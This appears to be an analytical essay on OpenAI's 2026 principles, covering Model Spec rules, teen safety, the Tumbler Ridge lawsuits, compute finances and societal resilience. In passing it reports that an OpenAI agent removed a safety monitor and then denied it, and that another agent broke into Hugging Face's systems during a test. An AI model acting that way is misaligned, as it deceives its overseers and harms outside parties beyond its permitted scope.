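Users get a lot of freedom under these rules. If someone asks for help with a tobacco company's business plan, OpenAI wants the model to write it and counts a lecture about ethics as a violation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training models to obey only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

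If a user asks for a letter that plays on his neighbor John's insecurities to turn John against the mayor, the model should refuse. It can offer to write a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. The ban on targeted political manipulation is a root rule, so the user can't lift it by explaining that he means well.

A cigarette company may well do more harm than one manipulative letter, but governments already regulate tobacco. Hardly anyone except the developer can stop a chatbot from writing a million such letters. This is a decent reason to treat the two requests differently, though OpenAI doesn't give it.

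The rule about political persuasion also slightly limits honest users' freedom. In another of OpenAI's examples, a father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments and information on subjects he cares about, but it shouldn't tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI can't tell whether he is who he says he is, and if the model did tailor its persuasion, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

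### The update of 29 October 2026

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open about what they know and do, support people's agency, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now take more consequential actions, so they have to understand what people intend, not just the specific instructions they receive.

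The model should use past conversations, memories and other context to work out what a user intends. It shouldn't guess that someone wants a one-sided answer, but it can argue for one side if the user explicitly asks.

OpenAI describes human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Agency can conflict with the freedom to get whatever one asks for. A student who wants ChatGPT to write her essay has more freedom if it complies, but she might gain more agency if it teaches her to write one. In the 2025 version, OpenAI put "maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" first among its general principles. The newer emphasis on agency gives the model more reason to raise concerns when a request seems bad for the person making it.

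OpenAI anticipated the risk that the model would nag users, or worse. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and help them reconsider. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots.

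That seems the right policy for adults, although Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. A harder case would be a man who has told ChatGPT for months that he wants to stop gambling and then asks it to compare tonight's betting odds. The new text seems to allow the model to remind him once, but then it should help him. A good friend might refuse, but would also know him far better than ChatGPT does.

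The update also lets users explicitly override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, such as an agent changing files that the user didn't mention. This instruction used to be a root rule and is now a default. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it made no practical difference according to an AI model he consulted. OpenAI left its red lines unchanged, including its refusal to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz found the old and new versions similar overall.

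OpenAI employees write the Model Spec, and a group of them from across the company approves each version. With this update, OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec. A week earlier, Constantin notes, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

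### Erotica for adults

Users and developers began asking for a "grown-up mode" after OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. In October 2025 Altman agreed. He wanted ChatGPT to "treat adult users like adults" and to write erotica for people who had verified their age, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI could have done this without changing its root rules, because the limit on erotica is a system rule that OpenAI can vary by age.

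The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed erotic chats in ChatGPT twice, then put them on hold indefinitely in March 2026, a month before Altman published the principles. Critics inside and outside the company feared that sexual chats would make people unhealthily attached to ChatGPT and that children would see them. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI first wanted to do long-term research on how intimate chats affect users and society, because hard data was lacking. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in September the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT's limits on erotica still applied.

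On paper, OpenAI followed Altman's rule. It was uncertain about a corrosive effect, so it waited for evidence. But it also had business reasons. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive, and OpenAI was dropping other side projects at the time. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" as one of its goals. So at least some of its limits protect the company as well as its users, probably including this one.

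The limit is also broader than the worry about attachment justifies. A short erotic story is much like what an adult can buy in a bookshop. A chatbot that remembers someone, flatters him and has sexual conversations with him every night is new, and there is a much stronger case for studying it first. OpenAI could allow the stories and hold back the companion chatbot. It would still need a reliable way to keep children out. That is a good reason for delay, but more research on attachment won't solve the problem.

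### Protecting teenagers

OpenAI has had strong legal reasons to restrict what teenagers can do. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had killed himself at 16, sued the company over ChatGPT's alleged role in his death. TechSpot mentioned further lawsuits over users' suicides in its article on adult mode. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, asked OpenAI and six other companies how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. That month OpenAI introduced parental controls, including one that blocks access at set times.

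OpenAI went further on 18 August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens, the default version for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. The teen version should also guide students toward answers rather than simply supply them, and it may not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user.

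Parents who link their accounts get alerts with limited information in a few high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations. This is a reasonable compromise on privacy. A girl with an eating disorder may be more willing to ask for help if her parents won't see every word, and they still learn that something is wrong.

The protections don't seem to work very well. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports on tests by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which called the product an "unacceptable risk" to teenagers. Robbie Torney, who leads the nonprofit's AI programs, said parents would expect the chatbot to alert them to trouble, avoid acting like a friend, and help with learning instead of doing the homework. His team found that it behaved much like the previous version on all three. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls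 ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports failures in five key areas.

Tests like these prove that the safeguards can fail, but they don't measure how often the safeguards fail for real teenagers. Still, a weak safeguard that parents trust could be worse than none, because the parents may supervise their children less.

OpenAI also has to work out who is a teenager. If one user in ten were a teenager and the company's estimates were right 95% of the time, then among 1,000 users it would treat 5 teenagers as adults and 45 adults as teenagers. It could miss fewer teenagers by restricting everyone whose age was in doubt, but then more adults would lose some of their freedom or have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document. Protecting teenagers therefore takes some freedom and privacy from adults, which seems fair if the protections work but much less fair if they don't.

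The FTC's newer inquiry concerns consumers in general. Curi (2026) first reported, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents in October 2026. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also planned to make executives testify. Stanciuc (2026) reports, in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, that OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively".

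The marketing materials could matter most for the empowerment principle. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers without deciding how much freedom a 15-year-old should have. If OpenAI advertised protections it knew didn't work, that could be enough for a case.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself. In June 2025 OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence. The company banned her account but did not alert the police. Altman apologized to the town the day before he published the principles, according to Harvey.

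British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September. The province's most serious allegation is that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. By then, survivors and others had brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In its defense, OpenAI says its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", its standard for going to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

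The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of two failures, one of which is that ChatGPT helped the shooter. The shooter allegedly used it for tactical advice, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026). If so, the model crossed OpenAI's own red line against facilitating violence, and no reasonable amount of freedom for users would excuse that.

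The other failure, the decision not to call the police, is harder to judge, and neither the empowerment principle nor the Model Spec helps much. The Spec governs what OpenAI's models do, but this decision was up to its staff. Altman's advice to err on the side of caution doesn't help either, because caution could mean reporting a user to prevent violence or not reporting her to protect her privacy.

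OpenAI has good reason not to report everyone who alarms it. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users wrote something frightening in a year, OpenAI would have 12,000 people to report. If 12 of them were going to attack somebody, the police would have to investigate about 1,000 harmless people for each attacker. Some of the harmless people would be novelists, and others would be trying to talk themselves out of violent thoughts and might stop talking to anyone if they expected a visit from the police.

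But this argument is about automatic flags. If the allegation is true, trained employees had read these conversations and thought OpenAI should call the police, which would have left far fewer cases to report. OpenAI's standard is also a poor fit for its position. The attack came eight months after the first flag, so it may not have been imminent in June 2025, but the police could have visited the girl's home, talked to her family and found out whether she had access to guns, none of which OpenAI could do. By banning her, OpenAI stopped serving someone it considered dangerous but lost its best chance of noticing if she got worse.

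A better rule would have OpenAI tell the police about credible plans to harm someone, even when the harm isn't imminent, after a trained person has reviewed the conversations. Many places expect therapists to break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone. OpenAI knows much less about its users than a therapist does, so it should require strong evidence, but it already accepts the basic idea when it alerts parents that their child is in danger.

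Nobody can be sure that a warning would have prevented the shooting, and OpenAI holds the best evidence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's premier also accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI may have legal reasons to withhold the chats until a court orders their release. But Altman's rule depends on learning from evidence, and without the chats, outsiders can't check what OpenAI should have learned.

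### Too permissive or too paternalistic

Elgan thinks OpenAI gives adults too little protection. He argues that by launching ChatGPT for Teens, the company admitted that it knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but chooses not to for adults, because the harmful features make money.

He is wrong about many of the restrictions. Adults have good reasons to read about violence, and a 40-year-old who wants an answer shouldn't have to sit through a lesson. His argument is much stronger for the rule about personal feelings. Lonely adults can become attached to a chatbot too, and most people would lose nothing if ChatGPT never hinted that it cared for them. OpenAI could make the rule a user-level default that users can override, so that someone who wanted a romantic character for a story could ask for one.

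OpenAI can also look paternalistic. Its models won't write erotica for adults who want it, it limits the persuasion that voters may request for themselves, and its refusals have frustrated security researchers. OpenAI seems to see merit in this complaint. When it revised the Model Spec in early 2025, it endorsed "intellectual freedom" and wrote that people should be able to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions".

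OpenAI's best reply is that many of the limits protect people other than the user, such as a neighbor who never agreed to receive a manipulative letter. This reply works for weapons, private information and political manipulation, but not for adult erotica, where the main risk, apart from children getting access, is to the person who asked for it. There OpenAI has to rely on uncertainty, which justifies only a temporary delay.

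Neither side has much data. The lawsuits describe terrible cases, but they can't show how common such harm is or how often ChatGPT helped someone in a crisis. In March 2026 OpenAI released tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec and reported broad improvement over time. But a model that always followed an overly strict rule would get a perfect score. To know when to relax a limit, OpenAI needs to measure both how often ChatGPT refuses harmless requests and how often its answers contribute to harm. If it published both figures for each of its main limits, users could see whether it was loosening them as Altman promised.

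## Universal prosperity: cheaper AI through very large investment

Freedom to use AI isn't worth much to people who can afford only a little of it. Altman's third principle, universal prosperity, depends on a chain of predictions: OpenAI's heavy spending on infrastructure will make AI much cheaper, everyone will then use a lot of it, and people will find new ways to create value, discover new science and live better.

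Altman thinks governments may also need new economic models for this prosperity to be "fully realized and widely shared". OpenAI can do a lot about infrastructure, but changes to the tax system are up to governments.

### Buying compute ahead of revenue

OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, and that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 the quarter before. Anthropic had almost $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, though it counts more of its sales through cloud partners as revenue than OpenAI does.

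OpenAI's growth then stalled. According to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), its annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. But a source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it isn't about to run out of money.

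There is good reason to buy compute early, because data centers take years to build. In August OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of capacity in Pike County, Ohio. It expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. If OpenAI leased capacity only after it had customers for all of it, those customers would have to wait years to use it.

Long contracts are also much cheaper than short ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and could bring in $40 billion a year. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that builders earn that much from customers who commit for only three to six months. Customers with five-year contracts pay roughly $10 billion to $19 billion a year per gigawatt.

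OpenAI can therefore more than halve its compute bill by promising to pay for years. But that promise becomes expensive if compute gets cheaper in the meantime. In early December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates, which can leave a company that has already agreed to a price paying more than new buyers.

### How much revenue the plan requires

*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. The company planned to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February it had given investors a figure of around $600 billion, though that may have covered fewer kinds of spending. It expected revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and a total cash shortfall of $278 billion over the five years.

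*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's newer revenue forecasts of about $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027. Revenue would then have to grow by about 49% a year to reach $350 billion in 2030. The table compares that path with one where revenue stays flat at $50 billion for a year and the same growth comes a year later.

| Year | Revenue on OpenAI's path | Revenue if growth comes a year late |
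|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| 2027 | $105 billion | $50 billion |
| 2028 | $157 billion | $105 billion |
| 2029 | $234 billion | $157 billion |
| 2030 | $350 billion | $234 billion |
| Total | $881 billion | $581 billion |

Even on OpenAI's own projections, compute and infrastructure would cost 97% of its revenue, before it paid its staff, its other bills and Microsoft's share. A one-year delay would cost it $300 billion, more than the shortfall it expected. It would have to raise that much more from investors, build less, or persuade its partners to pay for more of the construction.

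This rough calculation probably makes OpenAI's position look somewhat worse than it is. Partners finance much of the construction, as Stan points out, so OpenAI may not have to pay the full $856 billion by 2030. It may also be able to cancel some orders. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, and most of the total has no disclosed cancellation terms. The $730.4 billion equals nearly 15 years of revenue at OpenAI's current rate, although some of the contracts give upper limits rather than firm orders.

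OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter, so a forecast that it will triple again isn't absurd. But the plan leaves very little room for a bad year, and OpenAI had just gone two months without growth.

### Who owns the data centers

Altman offers vertical integration as a way to lower costs. OpenAI is developing its own chip, Jalapeño, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. If the chip works well, OpenAI could keep some of the profit that Nvidia now makes on its chips.

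So far, though, OpenAI rents much of its infrastructure from other companies. SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank, will own and run the Ohio campus, which will use only Nvidia's hardware. At one site in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, Oracle owns the chips OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Renting gives OpenAI more compute than it could afford to build, but the owners will expect a profit too.

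They also take on much of the risk. OpenAI starts paying for the Ohio campus only as each part becomes available. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and nobody else wants the site. Oracle has borrowed heavily to fulfill its OpenAI contract, and on 4 December the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record, Huxiu reports.

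If OpenAI's forecasts are wrong, investors in Oracle and Nvidia could lose a great deal of money, but users might not. Many investors in nineteenth-century railways were ruined, but the tracks remained and later companies ran trains on them. A new tenant could likewise take over a bankrupt data center at a lower rent. The comparison is imperfect because AI chips are out of date within a few years, while railway tracks last for decades.

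In January 2025, OpenAI promised to secure 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. It announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published three days after the principles, that it had already passed that total. Securing capacity is an easier standard to meet than building it, as the Ohio timetable shows.

Voters may be a bigger obstacle than money. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI projects, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. Two days later, OpenAI repeated an earlier promise to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. It also promised to protect other electricity customers if it canceled a project, use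 less power when the grid was under strain, and stop asking local officials for broad secrecy agreements.

These promises would help a family worried about its electricity bill, but not one that doesn't want a data center nearby. Altman wants key decisions to be made democratically, and where to build data centers is surely one of them. Many voters have said they don't want one nearby, which makes the universal prosperity he imagines harder to achieve.

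### Why AI has become cheaper

The cost of an answer from an AI model depends on how many calculations the model needs and how much each one costs. Better algorithms reduce the number of calculations, while better chips and cheaper electricity reduce the cost of each.

Altman's example suggests that algorithms have mattered more than hardware. The 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is a little over seven halvings. If the computation a dollar buys doubled over those roughly 16 months, which is a generous assumption, hardware would explain one halving. The other six would have to come from models that need less computation, better software for running them, and lower profit margins.

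Prices also fell too quickly in the autumn of 2026 for new data centers to be the cause. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad test of ability and cost 40% as much per task, Huxiu reports. Nineteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which was about as good as Fable 5.1 at most tasks and also cost 40% as much. In October Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of Astra's price.

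Some of these cuts may have come from competition rather than lower costs. Dina notes that Bloomberg attributed part of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue growth to "aggressive price cuts". OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales, so its investors are in effect paying for part of what its customers use. This benefits customers, but it won't last if investors become unwilling to fund the losses.

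OpenAI is a little inconsistent about why costs fall. In its April post on infrastructure, it lists lower costs among the things that more compute makes possible, but near the end it credits them to "greater efficiency". Both can be true, because researchers need a lot of compute to discover better algorithms, so building data centers lowers prices indirectly. More capacity also lets more people use AI at the same time, and a shortage would push prices up. But renting more copies of the same chip doesn't by itself make a given model cheaper to run.

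Altman also promises people "a lot of compute power", which is much more than access to a chatbot. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which gives some idea of how much one person can use. Giving each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users 1% of that, or $24 a day, would cost about $10.5 trillion a year at the same prices, roughly 30 times the revenue OpenAI hopes for in 2030.

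Falling prices might close a gap that large, but no construction program could. If the price of a given level of AI kept falling tenfold a year, the rate Altman estimated in 2025, then after three years the same service would cost about $10.5 billion a year. So Altman is right that AI has to get much cheaper before everyone can have a lot of it, and he may be right that it will, though the $856 billion isn't the most important reason to expect that.

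### Who gains from cheaper AI

The last step in Altman's argument, that cheap AI will make everyone's lives better, is the hardest to check. Businesses evidently think AI is worth paying for. Huxiu reports that by the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought Anthropic over $1 million in revenue within a year.

Their workers may or may not share in that gain. Suppose an accounting firm with ten employees buys AI tools that let each of them do twice as much work. It could double its output and raise everyone's pay, charge its clients less, keep the extra profit, or dismiss five people. Output per hour doubles in every case, so one can't tell from productivity statistics alone whether Altman's promise has come true. One also needs data on employment and labor's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners. Even then, AI's effect is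 hard to isolate because interest rates, trade and the data center boom itself affect all three figures.

OpenAI expects the Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 long-term jobs. At Huang's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, the campus's 8 gigawatts would cost around $400 billion, or $160 million for each long-term job. OpenAI and SB Energy are also each giving $40 million to the community, and OpenAI is offering Ohio's students $84 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool, or $100 for each of about 844,000 students. OpenAI expects the site to generate hundreds of millions of dollars in state and local taxes over its lifetime, which is a lot for a rural county but tiny compared with what the owners stand to earn if AI is as valuable as OpenAI thinks.

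### "New economic models"

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* makes a sympathetic argument for changing the economic system. As machines do more of the work, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots", so the remedy is to make everybody an owner. The argument depends on the prediction that AI will replace more labor than it creates demand for, which previous technologies mostly didn't do. But a country can set up a fund before it knows whether the prediction is right, and doing so would be much harder after a few people had become enormously rich.

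OpenAI had already proposed such a fund on 6 April 2026, three weeks before Altman published the principles. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that the company's policy paper on the "intelligence age" suggested a public wealth fund and safety-net programs that could respond quickly. The Decoder lists higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay among the paper's proposals. *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence* adds a "robot tax" on companies that cut their costs substantially by replacing workers with machines.

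So Altman's vague phrase in the principles had a fairly specific idea behind it, a wealth fund, although by June OpenAI was still only considering one.

A wealth fund would have to be enormous to make much difference to people's incomes. Suppose the US government received a tenth of OpenAI for free. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in late 2026, the stake would be worth $125 billion, or about $370 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each person would get about $15. To pay everyone $1,000 a year at that rate, the fund would need $8.5 trillion, nearly seven times the value of the whole company. It would need to own a large part of the economy, or AI companies would have to become far more valuable than they are.

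Higher capital gains taxes would fall on rich shareholders, presumably including Brockman, when they sold their shares. OpenAI deserves credit for proposing this. A corporate tax on AI profits would raise nothing from OpenAI for now, because it has no profits. A wealth fund has an advantage over a profit tax because its shares could gain value long before the company paid any tax.

Economists have long been wary of taxing machines, because machines make workers more productive, and most increases in living standards come from higher productivity. A robot tax is also hard to define. A bank that replaces 100 clerks with software would have to pay, but a new bank that never hired any clerks might not. The case for such a tax is stronger if AI destroys jobs faster than people can retrain, because slowing the change would give them time.

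Employers would pay for the four-day week unless their staff became more productive. Someone who works four days instead of five has to produce 25% more per hour to get the same amount done. AI might well make that possible in an office, but it's harder to see how it would in a nursing home.

### The mission or ordinary expansion

The Decoder read the third principle as a justification for business decisions. The size of OpenAI's spending can't show whether that reading is fair, because a company that wanted everyone to have AI would build a lot of data centers, and so would a company that only wanted to beat its competitors. Anthropic has signed $671.5 billion in compute contracts by AIStockWire's count, nearly as much as OpenAI, without adopting Altman's principles. OpenAI gave both kinds of reason for the Ohio campus, saying it wants to make its tools more affordable and to "maintain our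 lead".

OpenAI's priorities when money is short are better evidence. Huxiu reports that in early December Brockman told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as the company's most important measure of success until it went public. That measure favors work that brings in money soon. A student in a poor country who uses the free version will bring in little revenue soon, yet universal prosperity is supposed to be for people like that student. OpenAI can argue that it needs the money to build anything at all. Advertising also helps, because it lets OpenAI earn something from people who don't pay. Its advertising sales on Cyber Monday would come to about $3 billion if repeated every day for a year.

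Altman's decision not to go public in 2026 is better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to its mission. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that he said in September that OpenAI felt no pressure to list, and that it would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so "given everything happening with safety". A company that cared only about expansion would have been tempted to list as soon as it could. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it went public in November, while OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion privately. OpenAI had first hoped for $30 billion, and by 6 November it had only about $11 billion.

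Altman's reason for waiting to go public is believable, since OpenAI paused training its strongest models that same month. But investors' lack of interest soon gave the company a commercial reason to wait as well. It still plans to go public in 2027.

The delay in listing also keeps OpenAI's accounts private for longer. Anthropic had to disclose in its filings which compute contracts it could cancel, while most of the figures for OpenAI come from leaks. A listing would force OpenAI to publish audited accounts. If it also chose to report how much of its compute goes to free users, paying customers and its own research, outsiders could check whether the spending serves the people Altman says it is for.

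## Resilience: society-wide defence as a safety strategy

If AI becomes as cheap and common as Altman hopes, criminals and careless people will have it too. In his fourth principle, resilience, Altman argues that no lab can secure a good future alone, so society has to build defenses as AI improves. The most obvious reason is that OpenAI controls only its own models. Someone refused by ChatGPT can try a competitor's chatbot or download an open-weight model, so hospitals and software maintainers need defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses.

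Suppose someone wants to make a dangerous virus. OpenAI can try to stop them by training its model to refuse and filtering the model's answers. It can also help limit the damage if they succeed, for example by paying for cleaner air in schools. Altman promises both approaches and writes that resilience isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy.

Two imperfect protections can be much better than one. If the model's safeguards stopped 99 in 100 people like this man, and outside defenses stopped 9 in 10 of the rest, only 1 in 1,000 would succeed. The real result would probably be worse, because someone clever enough to get past the safeguards is likely to be better at getting past the defenses too.

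Outside defenses help least when the attacker is the AI itself. If a misaligned system were much more capable than people, it could search every defense for gaps at the same time. Safety would then have to depend mostly on alignment.

### "There is no way to align fire"

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the OpenAI Foundation in March 2026 to run its resilience program. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he writes that the early OpenAI team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues now consider alignment only part of what is needed. In an interview with Heath (*OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, 2026), he said that even the safest models wouldn't solve the problem of lost jobs. "There is no way to align fire," he added, and he thought the same was true of electricity.

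He is right about jobs. A model that did exactly what its users wanted could still put a lot of translators out of work. But the comparison with fire is misleading, because fire has no goals and nobody trains it. OpenAI decides how to train its models, and that training shapes a good part of their behavior. Zaremba evidently doesn't think alignment is hopeless, since model safety is one of the four areas his program funds, along with biology, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people.

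Zaremba's account of electricity also supports a stricter policy than OpenAI's. After the first power station lit up Manhattan in 1882, people died from electric shocks, and some cities considered giving up electricity. He credits insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and the National Electrical Code with making it safe. Most of these are requirements for the people who make and install electrical equipment, not ways for households to withstand bad wiring.

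Zaremba concedes that AI differs from earlier technologies in its speed. Societies had millennia to adapt to fire and decades to adapt to electricity, but he expects them to have only years for AI.

### GPT-2 and iterative deployment

OpenAI's method for giving society time is iterative deployment, which Altman traces to GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse, so in February 2019 it published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

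The method that grew out of this works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI tests a new model and decides which uses look too risky.
2. It releases the model with those uses restricted, sometimes to a small group first.
3. It watches what people do with the model, while schools, companies and governments get used to it.
4. It relaxes the limits that seem unnecessary and tightens the ones that failed.
5. It applies what it has learned to the next, stronger model.

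Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced". He is right that the release did little harm, but that doesn't make the worry unreasonable. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at one in ten, it should have expected a harmless release nine times out of ten. A single harmless release is therefore very weak evidence that the estimate was too high. The nine-month delay also had little downside, since few people needed the model.

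The fear was arguably premature rather than wrong. Spammers and propagandists did start using language models, but only once there were much better ones than GPT-2.

GPT-2's release is even weaker evidence about stronger systems. GPT-2 couldn't have broken into a computer network, so OpenAI could learn nothing from its release about models that can. Lessons carry over from one model to the next only if the two are fairly similar, and the most worrying models are those with abilities their predecessors lacked.

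Iterative deployment also assumes that a model does no harm until OpenAI releases it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Hugging Face had no chance to adapt to that model because it hadn't been released to the public.

The pace of releases also affects resilience. Altman writes that society and technology develop together and that this "requires time". OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Frequent releases aren't necessarily worse than rare ones, because smaller steps are easier to absorb, but a hospital that plans its computer budget once a year can't do much in two months.

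### Defenses against any pathogen

Altman's first example of resilience is a defense against engineered germs. A vaccine usually works against one germ or a few close relatives, and scientists can't design it until they have identified the germ. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccines received emergency approval about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was unusually fast. Pathogen-agnostic countermeasures are meant to work in the meantime, against germs nobody has seen before.

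| Countermeasure | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters | Fans push indoor air through material that traps airborne particles | On sale for decades, but most buildings have too few |
| Ultraviolet light near the ceiling | Lamps inactivate germs in the air above people's heads | Some hospitals have long used it against tuberculosis |
| Far-ultraviolet light | Lamps with a shorter wavelength can treat the air around people | On sale, but scientists are still studying long-term exposure and the ozone it produces |
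| Reusable respirators | A tight mask filters what the wearer breathes | On sale, but few essential workers have one |
| Broad genetic monitoring | Laboratories sequence all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage | Works in pilot programs with limited coverage |
| Broad-spectrum drugs | One drug acts on many kinds of virus | Mostly still in research |

Clean air could be very effective. If each sick person would otherwise infect three others, and cleaner air prevented two of every three infections, the outbreak would stop growing before anyone had identified the germ. This wouldn't work for a germ that spread through food, and it would do little for families who infect each other at home.

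Most of the equipment already exists, so the harder problem is getting people to buy and maintain it in years without a pandemic. A school has little reason to spend its budget on a pandemic that may never come, although the equipment would also reduce absences from colds and flu. OpenAI seems to understand this, writing in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* that biodefense is not only a technology problem and depends on public-health institutions, laboratories and manufacturing capacity.

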